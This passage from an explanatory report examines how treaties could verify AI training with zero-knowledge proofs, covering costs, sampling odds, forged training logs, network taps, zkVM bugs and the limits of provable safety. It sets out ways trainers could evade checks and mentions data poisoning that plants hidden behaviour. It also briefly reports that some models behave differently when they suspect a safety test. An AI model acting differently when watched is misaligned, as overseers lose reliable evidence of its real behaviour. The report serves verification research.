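The most expensive kind is the full-step proof, which covers all 126 layers in both directions. Even this proof checks only sampled entries within each matrix product. It needs about 2.6 × 10^13 constraints. A cluster of 1,024 GPUs, at a million constraints per second each, would finish in about seven hours:

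1,024 GPUs × 7 hours × $2 ≈ $14,000

For all 100,000 steps of the run, the bill would be

100,000 × $14,000 = $1.4 billion

or 14 times the cost of training. The same cluster would need about 80 years. By comparison, an average step of a $100 million run costs $1,000, so a verifier with a trusted cluster could rerun one for roughly that much. The extra $13,000 buys confidentiality.

The $14,000 estimate may also be too low for a real step because it assumes 2,048 tokens. A run with 15.6 trillion tokens and 100,000 steps would process about 156 million tokens per step. Each entry of the weight gradient sums contributions from all of them, so the verifier would have to sample the tokens as well or pay much more.

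Sampling the steps brings the cost down. VeriML and zkMLaaS, two earlier systems that Balan and colleagues describe, already proved only randomly chosen parts of training. Peigné and colleagues suggest this mix for the 405-billion-parameter run:

| What the trainer proves | Number | Time for each on 1,024 GPUs | Cost of each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One operation | 10,000 | 20 seconds | $12 | $120,000 |
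| One layer, forward or backward | 500 | 1.8 minutes | $60 | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers | 100 | 11 minutes | $360 | $36,000 |
| A full step | 10 | 7 hours | $14,000 | $140,000 |

The total cost is $326,000, or about 0.33% of the training budget, and the cluster could do the work in a week. Only ten of the 100,000 steps get a full-step proof.

Peigné and colleagues estimate that $15,000 to $25,000 would be enough for a verifier who cares only about a compute limit, because understating compute leaves traces in the shape of the model, the data and the network traffic. A verifier who wanted 500 to 1,000 full-step proofs to check more general claims would need $7 million to $14 million.

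Sampled proofs should also require less computation relative to training as models grow. If the width of every weight matrix doubles, the model has four times as many weights, but recomputing one sampled entry takes only about twice as much work.

### Which figures are measurements

The best-supported figure is for the slowdown caused by making training repeatable. Peigné and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s, with and without a fixed order of additions. The fixed order lengthened each step by 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% for 4,096 and 8.2% for 8,192. Nearly all the delay came from the backward pass of attention, which slows by 23% to 82% on its own.

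Applying these percentages to a model 58 times larger on 16,000 GPUs is an extrapolation. The test divided the model among GPUs in a way that is easy to make repeatable. Large runs often also split single matrix multiplications among the GPUs in a machine, which then have to add up their partial results. For large arrays, the only usable repeatable setting in Nvidia's software reduced the bandwidth for this exchange by 64%. Peigné and colleagues say this could add 6% to 10% to the time for a step, though they expect much of the delay to overlap with other work. They haven't tested this in a full run. They propose writing a custom routine to avoid the loss of bandwidth.

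Shavit's scheme and OVIG avoid this cost by tolerating small differences in a rerun. Cankaya's exact reruns do need repeatable arithmetic.

The hashing figure is partly based on measurement. An early version of the hashing software slowed training by 1.6% to 3.3%, and Peigné and colleagues expect an optimised version to slow it by 0.5% to 1.5%. The proof figures are all estimates. The figure of 90 constraints per multiplication could be from 50 to 150, depending on the design. The speed of a million constraints per second comes from existing zkVMs, and Peigné and colleagues warn that it may be optimistic for floating-point work.

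Storage could cost more than budgeted. Keeping the weights from the last 100 steps costs about $50,000 a year. At the same rate, keeping them from all 100,000 steps would cost $50 million a year. Rebuilding them from checkpoints would save storage, but answering thousands of challenges spread over the run could require repeating much of the training. The affordable option is to check each window of 100 steps before the trainer deletes its weights.

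### If the estimates are ten times too low

| Cost | Basis | Share of a $100 million run | Share if ten times higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeatable arithmetic | Measured on a small model | 1.6–8.2% | 16–82% |
| Hashing | Partly measured | 0.5–1.5% | 5–15% |
| Proofs for a compute limit | Estimated | 0.015–0.025% | 0.15–0.25% |
| Suggested mix of proofs | Estimated | 0.33% | 3.3% |
| 500–1,000 full-step proofs | Estimated | 7–14% | 70–140% |

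If proving were ten times slower than estimated, checking a compute limit would still be affordable. The suggested mix of proofs would also remain affordable, at $3.3 million. The 1,024 GPUs would need about 66 days to produce it, close to the length of the training run, so the proofs could still roughly keep pace with training. But hundreds of full-step proofs could cost as much as the training itself.

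A stricter verifier could cause the same increase. To catch errors in 0.1% of a matrix's entries instead of 1%, with the same confidence, the zkVM would have to check 46,052 entries instead of 4,605.

An error on the trainer's side would matter more. Peigné and colleagues aim to keep overhead to a single-digit percentage for a company that spends $100 million on a run. If repeatable arithmetic slowed a large cluster by even 20%, the scheme would miss that target however cheap the proofs became.

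Even if proofs turn out ten times cheaper than expected, a full-step proof for every step would cost $140 million, which is more than the training itself costs.

### How far the price could fall

Faster hardware will help less than the largest reported speedups would imply. Xia, Xu and Wang reviewed 20 designs for speeding up provers, some of them reported to be more than a thousand times faster than an ordinary processor. Only three had been tried on machine learning, all on small image networks. Speeding up one part of a prover also tends to leave another part as the bottleneck. One system made the sumcheck step about eight times faster, but the whole proof only 1.27 to 1.64 times faster. When Xia, Xu and Wang made four engineering changes to zkLLM, the proving time went from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

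Changing the model's number format has brought larger gains. The company Attestable reports proving 53 tokens per second, or about 0.02 seconds per token, for the 31-billion-parameter model Gemma 4 31B on one H100. zkLLM took 0.39 seconds per token for a smaller model on an older chip. Attestable's prover works directly on 8-bit whole numbers, for which the algebraic shortcuts are valid. Pre-training would have to use whole numbers to get the same benefit.

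For floating-point training, Peigné and colleagues hope to reduce the 90 constraints per multiplication to between 30 and 50, which would cut the price by about a half to two thirds. A working version of Freivalds' test for rounded numbers would save more. They estimate that it would cut the main cost of a proof by a factor of 10 to 100, lowering the bill for full-step proofs of all 100,000 steps from $1.4 billion to between $14 million and $140 million.

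## Does a valid proof show what the chips did?

A zero-knowledge proof of training shows that the trainer's committed numbers fit the declared procedure. It doesn't show which machines produced the numbers, or what else those machines were doing at the time. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a similar limit for oracles, the services that bring outside data to programs on a blockchain. An oracle can establish that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it rained.

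Suppose a trainer with 16,000 H100s declares a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold, and says it lasted 60 days. The chips would need only about 16 days for that run at 40% of their peak speed. The trainer could do the declared run honestly, spread its records over the 60 days, and use the other 44 for a secret run of about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Every proof about the declared run would still be valid.

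A trainer could in principle go further and invent whole runs, which Peigné and colleagues call "phantom computations". The genesis proof covers only one step, so their protocol relies on network taps to expose invented runs.

In the 60-day example, a tap would record 44 days of messages that match no declared step. Those messages would not prove a violation, because data centres also serve customers and run other research. Shavit found no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a neural network or doing other heavy computation, such as climate modelling. The zero-knowledge protocol checks one declared run, so the verifier would need another method, such as rerunning samples of the other work, to account for the rest of the traffic.

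### Forged training records

Researchers have already seen trainers' records fail as evidence. Jia and colleagues' *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced a training log that others can check. The verifier reruns a few segments of training between saved checkpoints, as in Shavit's later scheme. The log was mainly meant to settle disputes over who had trained a model. Producing a convincing log from a stolen copy of the finished weights was supposed to take about as much computation as the training itself.

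Other researchers soon produced false logs that passed the check and took less compute to make than honest training, as both *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) and *SciCheck* (2026) report. A later analysis, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), found systemic weaknesses that researchers could fix fully only with a better theory of how training works, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*.

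Forgery is harder to prevent under a treaty. Shavit points out that a state hiding a forbidden training run has the real training record to work from, and might willingly spend twice the cost of training to produce a false one. A scheme that only makes forgery as expensive as training would not stop such a state.

Later schemes therefore restrict what the trainer can choose. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, make the trainer fix the random starting weights and the order of the data in advance. They also check for an effect of recent training: a model fits text unusually well just after training on it, and this effect fades as training continues. If a checkpoint doesn't show the effect for the data that supposedly came just before it, the log is suspect. The tests can add as little as 1.3% to the computation, and they caught every attack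 on proof-of-learning published by then. But Choi and colleagues say their methods are not provably robust, and that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points.

Another change made reruns exact, so the verifier doesn't have to accept small differences. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained at a higher precision than they needed, rounded the intermediate results, and recorded some of the rounding decisions for the verifier. Training then gave identical results across three types of Nvidia GPU, for models of 23 million and 117 million parameters. Su and colleagues kept a tolerance in OVIG and accepted that it would miss cheating that barely changes the gradients.

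The newest scheme, from Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* (2026), has been tested on larger models, with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. It takes a quick fingerprint of the weights at every update and reruns a randomly chosen 1% of the updates. In the tests, this lengthened training by at most 19%. However, the program that signs the records runs on the trainer's own computers. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer can't copy or alter it. That may be enough for their purpose, a public leaderboard of research models, but a state could have specialists spend years trying to copy or alter the program.

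Peigné and colleagues' protocol fixes the data order in advance and requires exact agreement, so it leaves much less room for this kind of forgery. The verifier still checks only a small part of the run.

### What the samples catch

If a fraction f of the entries in an array is wrong, a random check lands on a correct entry with probability 1 − f. The chance that k checks all miss is

(1 − f)^k

For a small f, a verifier that accepts a risk τ of missing the errors needs about ln(1/τ) ÷ f checks. With τ = 10^−20 and f = 1%, this is 4,605, the number Peigné and colleagues use. If a tenth of the entries were wrong, 437 checks would be enough. But the array in the attention example has about 34 million entries, and if just one were wrong, 4,605 checks would find it only about once in 7,300 attempts.

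The same formula applies to whole steps. Suppose the verifier asks for full-step proofs of 1,000 steps out of 100,000, and each proof reliably exposes a false step:

| False steps | Share of the run | Chance that all go undetected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.0043% (4.3 × 10^−5) |
| 100 | 0.1% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 90% |
| 1 | 0.001% | 99% |

A trainer that falsifies one carefully chosen step therefore has a 1% chance of being caught. Each proof is almost impossible to forge, but the sampling limits the overall guarantee, which Peigné and colleagues call "detection-grade".

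The mix of proofs that takes less computation, with only ten full steps and 10,000 single operations among its checks, catches much less. Suppose the trainer falsifies one matrix multiplication in each of 1% of the steps. A step of Llama 3 405B has about 2,600 matrix multiplications across the forward and backward passes, so most of the small checks would miss the false one. The whole mix would catch this trainer roughly one time in six. If the trainer falsified every operation in those steps, the 10,000 single-operation checks would almost certainly catch it.

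These odds are good enough to enforce a compute limit. Each step is a 100,000th of the run, so a trainer would have to hide the equivalent of 10,000 steps to exceed its limit by 10%. Squeezing that much work into a few steps would make each one last hours or days instead of about a minute. Sampling can also enforce a ban on reinforcement learning if the forbidden training takes up a sizeable part of the run.

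Proving a random sample of steps is unlikely to catch a breach of a rule that bans some kind of data from training. One step of the Llama run processes about 156 million tokens, enough for more than 100,000 records of 1,000 tokens each, so a single false step could hold a lot of banned data. To catch one false step with 99% probability, the verifier would need proofs of 99,000 steps, which would cost about $1.4 billion. Even a small amount of banned data can matter. Liu and Sharma cite research that found it takes a nearly constant number of poisoned samples to plant a hidden behaviour in a language model.

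### Hidden compute and the tapped cable

Most of Peigné and colleagues' checks for understated compute compare the trainer's records with one another. These checks work against a trainer that commits to its real weights but lies about their shape. A more careful trainer could evade them by training a complete smaller model alongside the large one and committing only to the smaller one. If the smaller model took a tenth of the large one's compute, this would increase the total compute by about 10%.

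| Hidden work | What exposes it in the records | What exposes it if the records describe a real, smaller run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wider weight matrices | Openings that don't fit the declared shape | Traffic that the declared model can't explain |
| More layers | Gradients that don't match the declared last layer | Traffic that the declared model can't explain |
| More data | Batches with records outside the dataset's root | Gradients in the traffic that don't match the declared batches |
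| More steps | Nothing | More rounds of messages than declared steps |

For extra data, Peigné and colleagues give a formula. If the trainer used α times as much data as it declared, only 1/α of the batches come from the committed dataset, and Q random checks catch the difference with probability

1 − α^(−Q)

Detecting a tenfold excess with 99% probability takes two checks, a twofold excess takes seven, and an extra 10% takes 49. But the formula assumes that the trainer recorded the batches it actually used. Undeclared data also doesn't always mean undeclared compute, because replacing one record with another of the same length breaks a data rule but leaves the FLOP total unchanged.

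If a trainer keeps a consistent set of false records, all four checks can detect the extra work only if it sends traffic over a tapped cable. The tap records only traffic between servers. Eight H100s in one server could perform about 1.9 × 10^22 operations in 70 days, or 0.2% of the EU threshold. Two thousand such servers could perform 3.8 × 10^25, but they would have to exchange results over the cables to train one model. The tap is therefore a reasonable way to detect a run near the threshold.

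Network taps are poor at detecting smaller training runs. A single server could train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 450 billion tokens in 70 days without sending any traffic past a tap. Nvidia's NVL72 racks connect 72 GPUs through internal links, so nine times as many GPUs could communicate unobserved, even before counting any gain in chip speed.

The compute counter starts at zero for each run, so a trainer could also split one long run into several, each below the limit, and start each from the previous run's final weights. Shavit suggests requiring every run to start from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed, so that the verifier can check them later. Peigné and colleagues describe a similar addition to their protocol, but it still needs exact rules for generating and storing the starting weights.

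### Limits of the tap

Traffic inside servers also matters for the declared run. When GPUs in one server share a matrix multiplication, the verifier has only the trainer's records of the data they exchanged. Peigné and colleagues suggest that protected hardware on the GPU could fingerprint that data, but Nvidia's current version lacks the necessary interface and is too slow. Relying on such hardware would also mean trusting the chipmaker again.

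Even the traffic that the tap captures may be hard to match to a proof. Some common methods for adding up gradients send partial sums, which appear nowhere in the trainer's records. The trainer's software also assigns data to connections when the run starts. The verifier needs an independent record of those assignments, because otherwise the trainer could describe one set of messages as another.

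The tap uses a secret key to keep the verifier from testing guesses about the traffic. In the basic design, the trainer's side also holds this key and could use it to calculate a correct fingerprint for traffic that never existed. The verifier therefore has to know that each fingerprint came from the tap, through a channel that the trainer can't alter. Peigné and colleagues also leave open how to avoid confusion when the key changes.

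### Honest mistakes

Chips occasionally produce a wrong number without reporting a fault. Peigné and colleagues cite rates of one such error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so a run of Llama 3 405B's size would have roughly 100 to 1,000.

These errors could make an honest trainer look like a cheat. The trainer answers a challenge by repeating the step, but the repeat would not reproduce the error. The new numbers would not match the published roots, and the verifier would have to reject the run. If each error fell in a different step, a verifier that requested 1,000 full-step proofs would hit one to ten errors on average, so most honest runs would fail.

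The verifier could tolerate a few mismatches, but a dishonest trainer could exploit that tolerance. If it allowed ten failures in 1,000, a trainer could falsify about 1% of its steps and blame the hardware. Peigné and colleagues hope for a statistical test that can tell random faults from deliberate changes, but developing one would first require better data on how current chips fail. Without such a test, the strict rejection rule looks unworkable for a run of this length.

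### Newer ways of training

The basic protocol leaves out mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that all three are increasingly important for leading models. Each omission weakens the evidence that training stayed within a compute limit.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the compute depends on how many experts process each token. A trainer that secretly sent each token to twice as many experts as it declared would do nearly twice the expert computation, but the weight matrices would still have the right shapes. The trainer would therefore have to commit to the routing and also prove how the model ranks the experts and breaks ties. The routing also determines what data each machine sends to the others, so nobody can predict what the tap should record.

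Reinforcement learning also uses compute to generate text. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the training total can include compute used for answers that the trainer discards. If the trainer keeps ten answers out of 100, a proof can show where the ten came from, but the verifier also needs to know about the other 90. When a copy of the model fits in one server, much of this work may happen without any data crossing a tapped cable. Shavit adds that a trainer can't commit to its data at the start if the model will write that data during training.

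Verifying training across several sites requires taps on every link between machines, including links that belong to different companies or pass through different countries. Peigné and colleagues have not yet worked out how the verifier would combine fingerprints from taps with slightly different clocks when some of the operators might be dishonest.

A compute check that works only for dense pre-training in one data centre would still be useful for verifying that part of a model's training. If the developer spent much of the compute on reinforcement learning, the check would leave that share unverified.

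### When the proof software is wrong

The calculations above also assume that nobody can make a valid proof of a false statement. The mathematics supports this, but the software that implements it has had serious flaws. *SoK* (2024) is a systematic study of known vulnerabilities in SNARKs.

Most experience with flaws in zero-knowledge proof systems so far comes from blockchains. A flaw found in 2018 in Zcash, a cryptocurrency with private transactions, could have let an attacker create unlimited coins, according to Wen, Ke and colleagues' *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026). At the time of its disclosure, another flaw, in the rollup zkSync, put $1.9 billion at risk from a dishonest prover, according to *zkFuzz* (2025).

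zkVMs have the same problem. Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025), in *Arguzz*, tested six of them by altering the prover's calculations and seeing whether the verifier still accepted the proof. They found eleven bugs in three systems. The most serious was in RISC Zero, which Peigné and colleagues use as their reference zkVM. It allowed a valid proof that dividing 7 by 5 leaves a remainder of 0. RISC Zero had already been through security audits. Its developers fixed the bug and paid a $50,000 reward.

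In November 2026, Wen and colleagues reported 14 more bugs, all since fixed, from tests of six leading zkVMs. Their tool detected 25 of 37 known bugs, so it probably missed some new ones. They found that bugs cluster where a zkVM must express ordinary computer arithmetic as equations over a finite field. Peigné and colleagues' precompiles would do this for floating-point numbers, including their special cases for rounding. Developers have yet to write these precompiles, so a verifier can't learn anything about them from existing zkVM tests.

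The error can also be in the compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the zkVM. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) describes how a faulty translation can lead a zkVM to produce a valid proof for a different program from the one the programmer wrote. A verifier that had read only the proof checker's public source code would not notice.

Some bugs instead block honest proofs. *zkFuzz* mentions one in RISC Zero that rejected valid runs. Under a treaty, a trainer affected by such a bug would appear to be refusing a challenge.

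A bug that allows forgery would do more lasting damage, because a forged proof looks the same as an honest one. Wen and colleagues call such forgeries "invisible by construction". Suppose a treaty begins in 2029 and researchers discover a flaw in its zkVM in 2032. Fixing the flaw would protect later proofs, but the proofs from the previous three years would no longer show whether a trainer had complied. A rival's intelligence service might have found the flaw before the researchers did and kept it secret.

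To restore the record, each trainer would have to prove the sampled steps again with corrected software, which requires the old weights and data. Under the cheapest storage plan, the trainer would already have deleted the weights, so a treaty could require trainers to archive the weights and data for every sampled step. It could also require two proofs of each sample from independently written zkVMs, so that a forger would need a flaw in both. The second proof would raise the cost of the suggested mix of proofs from about 0.33% of the training budget to about 0.66%.

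## Can a safety rule be written so that a proof can check it?

Even a bug-free proof system can check a rule only if someone has written it as a program. The program, R, takes a public statement x and hidden data w, and returns yes or no. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the trainer has some w for which R(x, w) returns yes. For a compute limit, x holds the declared limit and the trainer's commitments, w holds the specification and the training records, and R adds up the operations. Liang and colleagues use the same form to prove claims about finished language models. Their x contains the model's architecture, the training objective, a set of test texts, a commitment to the weights and a claimed value, and their w contains the weights and the intermediate results.

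The proof doesn't check anything that R leaves out. Regulators might want rules of five kinds, and each loses more of its meaning in translation than the one above it:

| Rule | What a proof could establish |
| --- | --- |
| Compute limit | The operations in the committed run add up to no more than the declared limit |
| Ban on a type of training | The committed training procedure contains only permitted operations |
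| Data filter | At least a stated share of the committed records pass a public classifier |
| Test score | The model with these committed weights gets this score on this test |
| "This model is safe" | Unknown, because nobody has written R |

### Compute limits and banned methods

A proof can check a compute limit almost as written because the limit is already a number. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of mathematical proof as a tool for AI safety, gives a cap on training FLOP as an example of a property that a developer could prove in zero knowledge. The difficulty is deciding which operations count, because under the European Commission's rules this depends on their purpose, which can't be determined from the arithmetic.

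A ban on reinforcement learning is easier to evade. Peigné and colleagues would check compliance against the training specification, which would show whether the run used rewards. But suppose a model writes 100 answers to a hacking exercise, a grader picks the best ten, and the trainer adds them to an ordinary text dataset. The model then trains on them by predicting the next token, so the specification contains no rewards and the proof is valid. The trial and reward happened earlier, during data preparation. To close this gap, the rule would also have to cover where each record came from, but Balan and colleagues found that current systems can't fully verify the step from raw data to training set.

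Liang and colleagues also allow w to include an earlier checkpoint, so a proof can compare a model before and after training. A regulator could learn that the model had become better at predicting certain texts, but not what kind of training had made it better.

### Asking questions about hidden data

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system that lets a trainer answer questions about a neural network's training data while keeping the data secret. An earlier system, Confidential-PROFITT, covered only decision trees, a much simpler kind of model. It proved that the training had obeyed a fairness rule (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*).

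In ZkAudit, the trainer first publishes a commitment to every training example. A public source of random numbers then sets the order in which training uses the examples, so the trainer can't choose an order that steers the model. The trainer proves each training step and publishes a commitment to the final weights. An auditor can then send an audit function F, a program that takes the data and weights as input. The trainer runs F and publishes its output with a proof.

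Proving every step is practical only for small models. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues worked with image classifiers and a film recommender. For one classifier, proving a training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. They estimated from such timings that proving a whole run could cost as little as $282 if the trainer accepted a one-percentage-point loss in accuracy.

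The audits themselves were cheap:

- **Copyright.** Checking 1,020 flower photographs against a rights holder's picture cost $108.
- **Censorship.** Estimating where the recommender ranked a film, to within one percentage point, cost $10.59.
- **Changed inputs or settings.** Training the recommender a second time, to see how a change affected its recommendations, brought the total to $8,456.

The copyright audit also shows how a rule changes when it becomes a program. F reduces each picture to a list of numbers and checks that none of the lists is too similar to the rights holder's. A court would instead ask whether the trainer had copied a protected work. A copy could pass the check if its list didn't reflect the resemblance, and an independent photograph of the same flower could fail. The two sides also have to agree on F beforehand, because a function that printed the whole dataset would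 be a valid F too.

*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model was trained on a particular text, using only the finished model. It uses a public test called Min-K%, which is based on the tokens in the text to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. If even those probabilities are fairly high, the model was probably trained on the text. The proof reveals whether the score passed a threshold but keeps the score and the weights secret. The verifier can be sure that the trainer calculated the score correctly, but the test can still be wrong about whether the model was trained on the text.

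### Data that passes the filter

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit doesn't protect against poisoned data, which someone has altered to change the model's behaviour. The proof shows only that the trainer used the committed examples. A proof that every record passed a data filter wouldn't rule out poisoning either, because the filter can miss harmful data and the proof would still be valid.

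Sampling adds a smaller gap. If 3,000 randomly chosen records from a dataset of a billion all pass the classifier, almost a million others could still fail it.

Publishing the classifier also lets the trainer rewrite a forbidden text until it passes. The verifier could instead commit to a secret classifier and reveal it only after the trainer has committed to the data. This would make evasion harder, but an honest trainer wouldn't know in advance exactly which texts the rule allowed, and could reasonably complain if it failed the check.

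### Proofs of test scores

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to test results. The trainer runs a hidden model on a public test and proves that each answer came from weights with a particular hash. The trainer can publish the answers with their proofs, or use a further proof to show only the final score. A customer who later doubts an answer can demand a proof that it came from weights with the same hash. This makes it risky for a company to test a good model and then sell access to a cheaper one.

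The method worked on many kinds of model, but only on small ones. The largest language model in the experiments had 250,000 parameters, and each proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes). Each token needs its own proof, so a 100-token answer would take about 77 hours of computation, though several machines could share the work.

Proving has become much faster since then. At Attestable's reported rate of 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters, proving a test with 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take about 2.6 hours on one chip. As recently as April, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) called such proofs "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters and favoured running tests inside a trusted execution environment. Attestable's figure suggests this judgement is already out of date for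 models that use whole numbers. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) concludes that zero-knowledge proofs suit audits on demand, while trusted hardware or sampling is better for a constant stream of checks. A safety test before a model's release is an audit on demand, so the computation needed to prove its result may soon stop being the main obstacle.

Designing the test is a harder problem. South and colleagues write that a proved result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A trainer could train the model on a public test's answers and prove an excellent score. To prevent this, the verifier could at first publish only a hash of the test, then reveal the questions after the trainer has committed to the weights.

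Keeping the answers secret also makes it harder to find problems that the test wasn't designed to measure. South and colleagues give the example of a facial recognition system with a good overall score that works much better on white and male faces. An auditor could discover this from all the answers, but not from a proved average alone.

Many tests of language models also use another AI model as a judge. In the pilot study for *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026), such judges changed some of their scores when the grading was no longer blind. A proof could show that the judge model ran correctly on a given input, but the score would still depend on the information in that input.

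A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested, and some models voice this suspicion during safety tests. If such a model behaved well only for this reason, its proved score would be correct but would reveal little about how it behaved with customers.

### Guarantees for more than one input

A test covers only the inputs that someone included in it. For some small networks, a trainer can now prove a property of infinitely many inputs while keeping the weights secret. In August 2026, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, presented PANDA, a system that proves "local robustness". Given one input x₀ and a small number ε, the statement is

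for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, the model gives x the same label as x₀

Here the distance ‖x − x₀‖ is the largest change to any single number in the input. In Zhong and colleagues' example, a hospital has a model that predicts a patient's risk from reported symptoms. The hospital wants to show that a typo won't change the prediction, but publishing the weights could expose patients' data.

A small made-up case shows how such a guarantee is possible. Let g be the score for "high risk" minus the score for "low risk", so the model predicts low risk when g is negative. Suppose

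g(x) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5

At the input (1, 1), g is −0.5. If each number can change by up to 0.05, g can rise by at most 0.05 × (2 + 3) = 0.25, so it stays below zero and the prediction can't change. If each number can change by up to 0.2, g could rise by 1, to 0.5, so the prediction is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

Real networks contain curved functions, so g isn't this simple. PANDA uses an existing algorithm, CROWN, that encloses each curve between two straight lines and combines the lines into a simple upper limit on g. The prover does the long search for good lines outside the proof, then proves only that the lines enclose the curve, by checking four inequalities. This keeps the proof small, much as hints do in Peigné and colleagues' protocol. For networks with more than 2.9 million parameters, PANDA makes a proof in five minutes, and a verifier can check it in ten seconds. An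 earlier system for proving fairness, a related property, could handle only about 100 parameters.

PANDA is a large advance, but a 31-billion-parameter language model is still about 10,000 times bigger than its networks. The guarantee is also much weaker than safety, because it doesn't show that the original prediction was right and covers only inputs close to x₀. Two requests for the same dangerous information can use entirely different words, so a guarantee around one would not cover the other.

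### Hardware that runs only proven code

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes chips that would run a program only if it came with a mathematical proof that it meets a safety specification. The paper calls such a program "proof-carrying code" and such a chip "provably compliant hardware". Unlike Buterin's chips, which would run any program once they had a permit, these chips would check what the program could do.

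Tegmark and Omohundro assume an adversary much cleverer than people. Such an AI might find any flaw in a defence and persuade any human inspector, but it could not prove a false theorem. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, takes about 300 lines of code. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write both the program and its proof, as long as they kept control of the checker.

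They also argue that anything less than proof is inadequate. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate the property, and a hostile AI may find it. This argument applies to a mathematical model of the computer and doesn't show that the model matches the physical world.

Tegmark and Omohundro think neural networks are too messy for this kind of proof, so today's language models could not run on such chips. The two researchers would instead use networks to discover algorithms and have other AI tools rewrite those algorithms as ordinary code. In a toy example from Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI*, software examined a network that had learned to add, and it produced a short program that did the same thing. A formal verification tool then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly.

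In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to become good at proving theorems, and AI systems now write computer-checked proofs of famous open problems. But someone still has to train the networks that discover the algorithms, and a half-trained network has no proof of safety. Training chips would therefore need an exemption from a rule that requires such a proof, even though compute limits are meant to control training.

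### The missing specification

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four tasks: discovering the algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code and proving that it meets the specification. They would leave the specification to people, with help from AI. Critics see the specification as the main difficulty. A rule such as "never help a terrorist spread a virus" would need exact definitions of "help", "terrorist" and "virus" in terms of a program's inputs and outputs, and nobody knows how to write them.

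*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of methods that connect the specification to the world. A world model predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the actions against both. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the world model is accurate enough.

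Andrew Dickson makes a similar argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They could rule out certain bugs but not prove that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. An AI system that deals with people is even harder to model. A genuine photograph can mislead when someone posts it out of context, so a program can't identify misinformation from the content alone.

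Tegmark and Omohundro, who support these methods, would start with goals that are easy to specify, such as making it impossible to log in to a computer without valid credentials. Such goals are useful even if nobody can write down "don't drive humanity extinct", because meeting them would make it harder for an AI to steal money or break into a laboratory.

The other reply, from *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, is that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. If a machine must stay below 50 degrees, the model only has to prove that it will, not predict its exact temperature. The paper applies this to Dickson's claim that nobody can predict a new virus's effects without simulating an entire human body. A screening program could instead reject any virus unless it could rule out that the virus's proteins would let it into a human cell. This would also reject some useful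 gene therapies, and the paper admits that the full plan is beyond current abilities. Dickson's objection still partly holds, because genetic material can do harm in other ways, and each would need its own rule.

The two sides disagree less about general-purpose AI than their papers' titles suggest. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that these methods are unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety in it. It recommends them for areas such as power grids and supply chains. But compute thresholds apply mainly to large general-purpose models, many of which people use through natural language. Neither side offers a specification of "safe" for those models that a proof could check.

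Some of the strongest opponents of building superintelligence don't ask for a proof of safety. If Anyone Builds It's *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* answers "No", on the grounds that any proof about behaviour in the real world depends on assumptions that could be wrong. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their plan to drug approval, but drug regulators rely on trials, which are closer to a test score than to a mathematical proof. In his talk, Tegmark asks for "quantitative safety bounds at least", which good statistical evidence might partly meet.

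### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Nobody can write a program that checks whether a model is "safe", so lawmakers have used things they can measure, such as training cost. SB-1047, a California bill, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train or more than $10 million to fine-tune. Buterin argues in *d/acc* that training cost is already becoming a poor guide to danger, citing DeepSeek-V3's low training cost and the shift of spending towards inference. He thinks the bill was tied too closely to the technology of its day.

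A threshold in FLOP has the same weakness. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The European Commission's formula gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the EU threshold, for a model that Buterin ranked among the best at the time.

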